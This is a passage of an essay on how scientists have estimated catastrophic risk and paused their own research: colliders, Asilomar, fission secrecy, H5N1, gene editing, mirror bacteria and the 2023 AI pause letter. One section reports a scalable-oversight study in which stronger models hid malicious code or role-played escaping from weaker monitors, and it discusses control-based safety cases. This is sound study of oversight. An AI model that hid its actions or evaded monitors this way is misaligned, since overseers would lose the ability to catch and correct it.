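They argue that this reasoning would not forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, but there is no plausible way for it to do so. Not dropping the pencil is therefore just as likely to be fatal, and the two risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own argument. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that they were wrong and people should take safety reports at face value, the reader of the report above should still raise the estimated risk from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

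The second term shrinks if a different argument independently reaches the same conclusion, because both would then have to fail. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Extra safety margins within one argument do not have this effect. The three margins in Bravo's fallout forecast failed together because they depended on the same wrong picture of the cloud. The pessimistic assumptions in LA-602 had the same weakness, which is why the later measurements and computer simulations were useful.

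### Outside pressure on the colliders

Particle physicists faced this problem when people outside their field began to fear that new colliders might destroy the Earth, and one critic filed lawsuits. The first of these colliders was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Some feared it might create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert ordinary nuclei into more of the same until nothing else was left.

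The main reply was that cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can reach, and the Moon is still there. But a strangelet made that way would fly off at great speed, whereas a head-on collision in a collider could leave one moving slowly enough to react with the matter around it. In 1999, Dar, De Rújula and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Any dangerous products would eventually slow down and end up inside stars, and astronomers would see the stars exploding. From the number of explosions astronomers do see, the team calculated that the risk was below two in a billion per year of operation.

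That argument had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the risk the argument was meant to establish.

RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in its safety case. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even if planet-destroying disasters were common, only people on surviving planets would be there to consider the question. This is called an observation selection effect. After correcting for it, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The reviewers had missed a mistake in an important safety argument, but correcting it revealed no danger. One case cannot show how often that happens, but it is a reason not to assume that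 a failed argument makes disaster likely.

The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, was that it might make black holes. Physicists had assumed that any black hole it made would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which nobody had observed. In 2001 two physicists suggested using colliders to test whether the radiation was real, and critics reasonably asked how an effect that still needed testing could also guarantee safety.

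In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with three arguments. First, several theories predict that such black holes would decay quickly. Second, even stable ones would probably keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would long have been producing charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth, with no ill effect. Third, stable, neutral black holes would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will otherwise last, or would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

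Giddings and Mangano gave no probability in their paper, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano gave one of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. By the reasoning above, such a number is almost irrelevant, because the chance that physicists have overlooked something is much larger. The three arguments deserve more weight than the number, because each still applies if the one before it fails.

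Ord and colleagues were still not satisfied. If people should accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety case has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being wrong, then the chance of disaster if it is wrong has to be below 0.15 per cent. They saw no argument that the chance was that low and wanted people from outside physics to help examine the question, but the collider went into operation anyway.

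### A Compton constant for AI

In May 2025 Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate the Compton constant, their chance of losing control of advanced AI, before releasing extremely powerful systems. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) introduced the name in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, a paper Tegmark co-wrote. They call the story of Compton's estimate apocryphal, but they also write that the estimate led him to support the Trinity test, and they give a figure ten times higher than the one Buck published. Tegmark said, in remarks quoted by PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations*, that it was not enough for companies to say "we feel good about it". He hoped that a figure calculated by several companies would create political pressure for common safety rules. His own estimate was 90 per cent, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super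 intelligence* (2025).

The paper contains no such estimate. Engels and colleagues studied scalable oversight, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones, by having language models play four games. In one game, the stronger model hid malicious behaviour in a program and the weaker one tried to spot it. They rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability if trusted models supervised slightly stronger ones in a series of steps, using the number of steps that worked best.

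| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate between two models | 51.7% |
| Finding a hidden traitor (the party game Mafia) | 13.5% |
| Spotting malicious code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI's escape in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The best result is close to the 50 per cent that a judge would get by guessing. But the models played deceivers only because they were instructed to, and describing an escape in a story is much easier than carrying one out. Engels and colleagues present the work as a first step and hope that more realistic tests will eventually yield the constant. They add that the risk would accumulate each time the situation recurred. If humans had a 10 per cent chance of losing control each time, they would probably have lost it by the seventh.

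The physicists of 1945 understood the forces involved well enough to know which assumptions about unmeasured quantities were pessimistic. AI researchers have no comparable theory to predict what aims a system will acquire in training, or how well a weak overseer will do against a far stronger system, so it is hard to say which assumptions would be pessimistic. They also lack natural evidence like the cosmic-ray collisions used to assess the safety of particle colliders. Published opinions on the risk range from Yann LeCun's view that it is negligible to Geoffrey Hinton's view that loss of control is the default outcome, with Dario Amodei at 10 to 20 per cent in 2023. A small chance of a flaw in the argument barely changes an estimate of 10 per cent. The difficulty is that these figures are personal judgements, with no shared calculation to check.

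*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the difference from other fields is one of degree. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either, and decision-makers must work with rough expert probabilities. That is a good reason to ask companies for their estimates, but it doesn't make them comparable to a calculation like the one in LA-602. Naming the estimates after Compton could suggest that they are.

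A safety case gives a structured argument, rather than a single number, for why a system is safe enough to use in a particular way. Korbak and colleagues have outlined one based on control techniques, which are meant to work even if the AI tries to defeat them. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that nobody has yet demonstrated such a case for a powerful and possibly misaligned system. It also found no documented use of scalable oversight protocols in production at frontier AI companies.

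The argument in a finished safety case could still be wrong. Ord and colleagues recommend that one team assess the risk while another tries to demonstrate it, and that researchers check the argument's predictions against smaller, more common failures. The second check should be easier for AI than it was for colliders, which had no minor black-hole accidents to learn from. If a company argues that its monitoring would catch an AI attempting something catastrophic, outsiders can ask how often the same monitoring has missed something trivial.

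## The recombinant DNA moratorium and the Asilomar conference, 1974 to 1976

In 1974, molecular biologists called for a halt to some of their own field's experiments. They had no argument that the danger was negligible, unlike the physicists who built the bomb and the colliders, who went ahead once they had such an argument.

### The feared accident

By 1972 scientists could make recombinant DNA with restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA at particular sequences. One of them, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends that attach to any other DNA cut the same way. A researcher could insert a gene from an animal or a virus into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA found in bacteria, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. As the bacterium multiplied, it copied the new gene.

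The usual host bacterium was *Escherichia coli*, some strains of which live in the human gut. It can exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Scientists feared that a laboratory strain carrying genes for a toxin, for antibiotic resistance or from a tumour virus would infect a worker and spread, and that nobody would be able to stop it. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, raised one of the stranger possibilities, that gut bacteria able to digest cellulose might deprive people of roughage and so cause bowel disease.

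### From a telephone call to a moratorium

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned an experiment of this kind with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Millions of people had already received SV40 by accident in polio vaccine, with no sign of extra cancers, but nobody had put its genes into a gut bacterium. Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz began the work in December 1970, according to Yi (2025), and described it in June 1971 at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. On 28 June, Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, phoned Berg to object. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, quotes Pollack calling the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, from 1975 to 1981, so he had a stake in the outcome.

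Berg was annoyed but consulted colleagues, including the virologist David Baltimore, who thought the chance of harm was small but could not argue that it was zero. That autumn Berg postponed putting the virus's genes into *E. coli*. Mertz had already decided to drop the project. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for an institute concerned with AI risk, quotes Mertz as saying she was unwilling to be responsible for even a one in 10³⁰ chance of something dangerous. She did not mean the figure literally, but it implies a far stricter standard than the three in a million attributed to Compton.

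In June 1973, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) told a conference that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had used EcoRI to join two plasmids. Berg's earlier method had required rare enzymes and skill, but he later said the new one could be a high-school experiment. Two researchers asked for a discussion of the hazards. The next morning, after discussing them for about half an hour, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to form a committee, and the academy asked Berg to lead it.

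Berg and six others met for a day in April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do the experiments. Nobody there was an expert on plasmids, and Cohen found out about the meeting a day too late. He feared that the committee would restrict other people's research more than its own, and threatened to write a letter separate from the committee's. Berg responded by inviting Cohen, Boyer and several others to sign the committee's letter, so the inventors of the technique were among the eleven people who asked for a halt.

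Their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), appeared in *Science* on 26 July. They asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

- Type 1 was making new plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to produce toxins, where those bacteria did not already have it. It also covered plasmids that combined resistance to several medically useful antibiotics in ways unknown in nature.
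- Type 2 was joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids, or to other DNA that can copy itself.

They asked only that scientists "carefully weigh" plans to link other animal DNA to bacterial DNA. According to Grace, the committee kept its list short partly so that more people would accept it. The signatories admitted that their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The halt was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. The question was to be discussed at an international meeting early in 1975.

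### Three and a half days at Asilomar

That meeting opened on 24 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre on the California coast. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. The organizers had invited people who were doing or planning the research, people chosen by the session chairmen, and experts on the hazards. The journalists had agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. Baltimore told the opening session that the meeting would not discuss biological weapons or the genetic engineering of people. He also warned that if those present could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

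The scientists at Asilomar disagreed about how strict the rules should be. A working group on plasmids proposed a long and cautious scheme for classifying experiments. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, asked which of its members had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted they had too little experience. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the letter calling for the moratorium but now wanted it lifted without such restrictions. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked what had changed in six months.

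The group on animal viruses was more relaxed, and all but one of its members thought that existing rules for tumour viruses were adequate for most experiments. The one dissenter, NIH virologist Andrew Lewis, wrote a minority report saying that the work should wait for safer vectors, the plasmids or viruses that carry DNA into a cell. A day later the group unanimously endorsed a revised report closer to Lewis's position.

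On the third evening, a panel of lawyers spoke. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained negligence, strict liability and workers' compensation to the scientists, and suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up controlling their laboratories. The lawyers added no evidence about bacteria, but they made the consequences of failing to agree look much worse. Berg told Grace that a number of the scientists "blanched", and that the session changed the outcome dramatically. Fredrickson thought it also made them determined to show that they could finish what they had started.

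The organisers spent that night writing a provisional statement. They had decided not to allow a vote, one of them recalled, "because we thought we would be voted down". In the morning, with a noon deadline, the British-based biologist Sydney Brenner proposed testing opinion on a sentence saying that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over". Nearly everyone raised a hand. The participants argued over the details until the lunch bell rang, and Berg called for a vote on the whole statement. Cohen protested that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording. Only four or five people voted against, among them Cohen, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg.

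The consensus was weaker than it looks from the vote count. Cohen later said that people with contrary views had been afraid to speak. Anderson voted in favour because there had been no time to consider all the issues. The organisers revised the text after the meeting, and Robert Sinsheimer, one of the more cautious participants, complained that the final version differed in several significant ways from the one he and the others had voted on.

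The moratorium had already stopped the disputed experiments, so the people most eager to resume them had a reason to accept safeguards. This gave the cautious side an advantage that the worried researchers in *AI 2027* lacked.

### Matching containment to risk

Participants agreed that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, starting strict and changing as evidence came in. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory. Biological containment, which Brenner championed at the meeting, relies on bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory and on vectors that can grow only in those bacteria. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, each adding to the one before.

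| Level | Physical containment | Biological containment | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no food or drink, prompt disinfection | None required | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Existing vectors, until safer ones are available | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes |
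| Moderate | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards | Bacteria and vectors much less able to multiply outside the laboratory | Copying random fragments of mammal DNA in bacteria |
| High | Air locks, showers, changes of clothing, treatment of waste and exhaust air | Rigorously tested bacteria and vectors that can grow only in the laboratory | The riskier experiments with disease-causing bacteria |

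For the time being, they ruled out copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of a culture that could make harmful products.

Berg and colleagues admitted that the first estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive". Using two kinds of barrier was a reasonable response to that uncertainty because both would have to fail for harm to occur, as with independent safety arguments. The organisers expected weakened bacteria to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude", which proved too optimistic. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, told Grace about later tests in which supposedly disabled strains survived by feeding on ordinary *E. coli* that had broken open. Escaped strains might survive the same way in sewers and human guts, where ordinary *E. coli* is plentiful.

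An NIH advisory committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules the day after the meeting. In July 1975 the committee drafted permanent guidelines, but 48 biologists attacked the draft for lowering the safety standards, and the committee had to revise it. NIH published the final guidelines on 23 June 1976, sixteen months after the meeting. According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015), the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a televised debate the same day on banning all such research, including at Harvard and MIT. The council imposed a three-month halt and later extended it to six months.

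### Whether scientists complied

There is no known breach of the moratorium. Grace and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* both report that everyone observed it. That claim is less safe, because nobody enforced the moratorium and Grace's support comes from articles by Berg and Singer, who had helped to organise the halt and wanted it to succeed. Grace also interviewed Berg, Baltimore and Church, but Baltimore was another organiser and Church was not at the meeting.

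Other evidence makes wide compliance plausible. Curtiss sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum that included a pledge to stop Type 1 experiments already under way. The French research funding agency imposed a similar halt through its grant reviews, so compliance there was not entirely voluntary. Watson later complained that he had lost a couple of years thinking about regulations instead of science.

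But biologists of the time did not always keep safety promises. Before the moratorium, Lewis had persuaded NIH to share certain hybrid viruses only with researchers who signed an agreement to take precautions. Fredrickson notes that a number of those who signed did not comply.

Scientists did break the later rules. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for an American bioethics commission, describes the best-known case. Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich and colleagues at UCSF copied the rat insulin gene using a vector that the NIH committee had provisionally approved in January but the NIH director had not yet certified. Peter Seeburg, also at UCSF, used the same vector for the rat growth hormone gene. Ullrich's team learned of the mistake on 1 March. The head of the laboratory discussed it with the deputy director of NIH, and Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. The team repeated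 the work with a different vector, certified on 18 April, and announced its success at a press conference on 23 May without mentioning the breach.

Cook-Deegan describes the breach as inadvertent and says the certified vector was less safe than the one Ullrich had to abandon. The silence about the breach is harder to excuse. The public learned of it only that autumn, when The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other scientists were asking how the group had worked so quickly under the rules. A Harvard team was taking considerably longer over similar experiments, so a laboratory that ignored the rules could finish before one that followed them.

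Cook-Deegan also lists experiments at Harvard that went ahead without the required agreement with NIH. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried without authorisation to treat two patients in Israel and Italy with recombinant DNA. An investigation found that he had broken the DNA guidelines and the federal rules protecting human subjects. NIH penalised his existing grants and limited his access to new ones for three years.

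The moratorium had no known breaches and the later guidelines had several, but this does not necessarily mean that voluntary restraint works better than rules. The guidelines covered more experiments over a longer period, and they created approvals and agreements that investigators could check. The moratorium required no certificates, so a missing one could not have revealed a Type 2 experiment done quietly in October 1974.

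### What made restraint easier

The moratorium was a relatively small restriction. It covered two types of experiment and lasted seven months, from the letter to the meeting that ended it. Scientists could work on something else in the meantime and knew when the question would come up again. The field was also small, and its leading members had signed the letter. Anyone who ignored the moratorium would have had to publish the results where those members would see them.

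Most of these scientists also depended on public money. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the NIH committee, argues in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that researchers were likely to follow the later guidelines because they could lose their funding if they broke them. The American moratorium carried no such penalty, so this cannot fully explain it, but grant-funded scientists still had reason to avoid a scandal.

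Commercial pressure was still weak in 1974. Berg told Grace that interest in banning the technology faded once companies saw money in it. He advised publicly funded scientists to seek common cause with the public before commercial interests arrive. But Berg and Baltimore both said that companies followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily. Berg thought they feared pickets outside their plants, and they could afford the most secure laboratories. This again relies on the organisers' word, but fear of local protest is a believable motive.

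### The critics and the organisers' reply

Science for the People, an activist group of scientists, sent the meeting an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own. The group wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter. The historian Sheldon Krimsky later criticised the organisers for drawing experts from too few fields, with few people from public health and none from environmental groups. Most of those invited stood to gain from the research. Krimsky also found the agenda too narrow, because it centred on experiments the participants wanted to do and neglected commercial uses and deliberate misuse.

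Some of the participants' own remarks support the charge of self-interest. Berg was struck by how readily scientists saw risks in other people's experiments but not in their own. Pollack admitted that raising the alarm had been easier because it did not threaten his career, and said that "a shade comes over your eyes" when a problem affects your own work.

Berg and Baltimore replied that the narrow agenda allowed the meeting to succeed. They had three and a half days and an immediate question about laboratory safety, which was at least partly scientific. They felt they had no control over germ warfare and no special authority on ethics. Baltimore doubted that a similar meeting could settle the dispute over stem cells, where people disagree about religion and values. Krimsky conceded that inviting a wider range of people would have risked losing control of the issues.

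This is a good defence of the meeting as a way to write laboratory rules, but a poor defence of it as a model for governing a whole technology. The plasmid group itself had warned that military applications might be the greatest danger and called for a treaty to ban them. After the fall of the Soviet Union, it emerged that Soviet scientists had used recombinant DNA to engineer biological weapons. Baltimore still thinks natural organisms would make more promising weapons, so it is unclear how much harm was done by leaving weapons out of the discussion. Church thinks the participants should have been worrying about deliberate misuse. When scientists met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary, biological weapons were on the programme.

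### Whether the danger was real

Berg wrote that by 2004 scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health. This is probably because the hazard was very small from the start, not because of the guidelines. NIH relaxed them rapidly in the early 1980s and the research grew enormously, but the feared epidemic still never happened.

This does not mean the moratorium was a mistake. Berg told Grace that the committee members had mostly expected little or no risk, but none could say the risk was zero. Someone who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of disaster may be right to take precautions, even though they expect no disaster 99 times out of 100. Watson came to think the whole exercise was a mistake, while Berg said that they had overestimated the risk but had chosen prudently given that they had no data.

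A fairer test is whether the evidence available in 1975 already pointed to safety, and some of it did. Bernard Davis, a Harvard bacteriologist, had written to Berg that gut bacteria were already picking up foreign DNA, and that any combination with a natural advantage would have spread long ago. Anderson and a colleague presented experiments suggesting that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. According to Fredrickson, the debate moved too fast for people to consider such evidence properly, and in 1977 another conference used similar reasoning to dismiss the danger of turning K-12 into an epidemic strain. But Davis's argument had a gap, as Grace points out, because scientists choose which genes to combine and so may produce organisms that have never occurred in nature. Researchers later altered a mousepox virus in a way they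 expected to make it less harmful, but the change made it more harmful.

Walters estimates that Asilomar and the NIH committee set the research back by two or three years at most. It is much less certain how much safety that delay would have provided if the danger had been real. Grace imagines organisms escaping from a laboratory about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance of an outbreak. The precautions would halve the harm from an organism that causes a brief stomach ache, but if the organism could destroy civilisation, they would delay the catastrophe by only about a month.

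## Other voluntary research pauses and whether they held

As far as anyone knows, biologists kept to the recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974. Scientists have asked their colleagues for similar restraint before and since. One of these pauses lasted six times as long as planned, and another fell apart within weeks.

### Fission results, 1939 and 1940

In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron strikes it. If each split released enough neutrons, a chain reaction might follow, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, wanted to keep any such result from Germany. This first case therefore concerned publication, and the experiments continued.

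Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) reconstructs the attempt from letters and cables. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group, that a cable might follow if physicists in New York agreed to hold back results. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot about his own fission research and did not mention secrecy. When no cable came for weeks, the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

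Fermi's group had found the same thing. Fermi thought secrecy was wrong in principle, but he went along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the group's paper. At the end of March Szilard's circle cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in the United States, England, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, a competing group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts.

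Joliot's group answered that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". A news release had given them the false impression that the Washington group had already announced their discovery. They later recalled that Joliot also believed in open science, and that the group doubted everyone would keep an unprecedented pact that seemed to come from two refugees. They needed to publish first to win money for nuclear power, and they expected the private manuscripts to reach Germany anyway. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of 1945, attributes the refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review*, but Joliot's cable mentions the news release.

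The Columbia group then released its papers as well. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. According to Weart, the estimate led to official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

A second attempt, in 1940, worked. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, asked American journal editors to send fission papers to a committee before printing them. The committee circulated the sensitive ones to a few researchers and promised to publish them eventually, with their original dates. Szilard had earlier suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications, and Breit's promise was a cheaper way to protect their careers. By then German troops were overrunning France, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit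 that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier. Smyth congratulated scientists on their "complete cooperation" and wrote that the scheme was still nominally in force in June 1945.

Even before Breit's committee began work, Fermi had reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists got this wrong, gave up on carbon and never obtained enough of the rare deuterium that they tried to use instead. Weart thinks that publishing the measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Hatz, however, cites Grace's finding that Szilard's efforts had at best limited or ambiguous success. Both views are reasonable, because the secrecy hid one of the best ways to produce a chain reaction but came too late to hide that one was possible.

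### Bird flu research from 2012

In 2011, two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. An American advisory board recommended removing details from both laboratories' papers, then changed its mind in March 2012.

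In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to a 60-day halt on any research likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They also promised not to experiment with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). They extended the halt and ended it after a year.

There is no known breach of the H5N1 research pause. In May 2013 a team in Harbin, China, described 127 hybrids of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic flu, some of which spread between guinea pigs. The team said it had finished these experiments before the pause began, and that the pause had stopped it from moving on to ferrets, according to *Study: Lab-made H5N1-H1N1 viruses spread in guinea pigs* (2013) from CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota. If this is true, the pause stopped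 a specific and important experiment, but outsiders had only the team's word for the dates.

The researchers also decided for themselves when to resume. MDedge's *H5N1 flu researchers lift self-imposed moratorium* quotes Fouchier as saying that all 40 signatories, one more than at the start, believed the benefits outweighed the risks. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision "premature and irresponsible" because nobody had done an independent assessment. According to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), Kawaoka still had to wait because NIH funded his work and the American funding rules were unfinished. Fouchier planned to restart only the part of his work that NIH did not fund.

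The next pause came from the funder, the US government. In 2014 its laboratories mishandled live anthrax, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. That October it stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals, until it had a new policy. Agency heads could exempt work that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, and lasted until December 2017.

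The boundaries of the pause on gain-of-function research were unclear. NIH decided that the pause did not cover the coronavirus research it funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. At a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, who directed the responsible NIH institute, argued about whether this was "gain-of-function" research. Epstein points out that they were using different definitions. The review system that replaced the pause assessed only four proposals in seven years. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create an enhanced pandemic pathogen. Either many of them misunderstood the term or most of this research escaped review.

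In May 2025 a presidential order again suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous work of this kind. That July, NIH froze funding for 40 experiments (Reason, 2025). The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) then banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, with no end date. Researchers who fail to report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The ban does not cover privately funded research, and extending it would require a new law. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad definitions could block research needed to fight infectious disease (ASM, 2026).

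### Gene-edited babies

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm in a way that the resulting children can pass on. CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, made this practical in the early 2010s. In March 2015, Edward Lanphier and four colleagues published a call for a voluntary moratorium in *Nature*. A week later in *Science*, 18 authors, including Berg and Baltimore from the Asilomar meeting, urged scientists to strongly discourage any clinical use while society discussed it. In December, the organisers of an international summit in Washington said that going ahead would be irresponsible until the safety problems were solved and there was broad social agreement. None of these statements set an end date.

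In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from edited embryos. The edits were meant to disable a gene called *CCR5* to make the children resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had heard about the plan or the pregnancy but had not raised a public alarm. Chinese investigators said that He Jiankui had raised the money privately and evaded oversight. A third child was born in 2019, and that December a court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for illegal medical practice.

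The breach led to demands for firmer commitments. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, again including Berg, proposed in *Nature* that governments publicly pledge not to permit clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. No global moratorium followed, but national laws impose many of the same restrictions. Asimov's *The Biorisk Question*, an essay from a biotechnology company, counts more than 70 countries that have outlawed heritable editing. Henry Greely, a Stanford law professor who co-wrote the 2015 *Science* article, said at a Stanford FSI *Health Policy Forum* that the international guidance had largely held. That is a fair description of the profession as a whole, although a single researcher was able to create the first gene-edited children despite the guidance.

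### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms. Living things use only one form in their DNA and one in their proteins, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Natural antibodies and antibiotics might not work on it, and the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might not recognise it. If it escaped, it could spread through people, crops and wild ecosystems with little to stop it.

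In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about the danger of mirror bacteria. They recommended that research aimed at creating the bacteria should not be permitted or funded unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that several of the scientists who now oppose mirror bacteria had tried to make them. Greely was not convinced that mirror bacteria would end all life on Earth, but thought the risk was large enough to justify action.

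The request not to create mirror organisms seems to have held so far. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reported in July that no research group was known to be working on one. The United States, the European Union and China had all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. The 2026 American funding ban explicitly covers creating mirror organisms. However, researchers still make mirror versions of individual molecules, partly because these could become longer-lasting drugs, and other teams are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch. Progress in both fields would make a mirror cell easier to build without anyone violating the request.

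Kalra, Crawford and colleagues warn in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) that there would be few reliable signs that someone was close to creating mirror life. Nield reported in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (November 2026) that it may now be possible to detect mirror life. A test would be useful, but it might detect mirror organisms only after they could no longer be contained. Kalra and colleagues therefore want the United States to work with China on shared restraint and to promise not to build mirror life even if it suspects someone else of trying.

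### The AI letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key developers. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose it. They cited society's restraint over changing the human germline and over gain-of-function research as precedents, although He Jiankui had already edited the human germline and gain-of-function research had repeatedly stopped and restarted.

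More than 30,000 people eventually signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. They included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but not the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In May 2023 Google announced that it was training Gemini, its next major model. In July Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched an AI company, xAI. No government imposed a pause during the six months.

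OpenAI's position was less clear. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. He also said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was doing other work on top of GPT-4. If he was right about GPT-5, the company could have promised part of what the signatories wanted with little immediate change to its plans. It did not, and outsiders could not check what it was training.

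### Which conditions go with success

The table separates the two fission attempts and the two pauses in virus research, because they ended differently.

| Pause | Request | Who agreed | Length | Whether it held | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Delay printing of results | Leading American and British physicists, but not Joliot | A few weeks | No | The French published and the Americans followed |
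| Fission, 1940 | Let a committee screen papers | American journals and physicists | About five years | Yes | Still nominally in force in June 1945 |
| H5N1, 2012 | Stop making the virus more transmissible in mammals | 39 flu researchers | 60 days planned, one year kept | No known breach | The signatories ended it |
| US virus funding, 2014 | Stop funding certain experiments | No signatories, a government decision | Three years | Yes for funded projects, with a dispute over scope | A new review policy |
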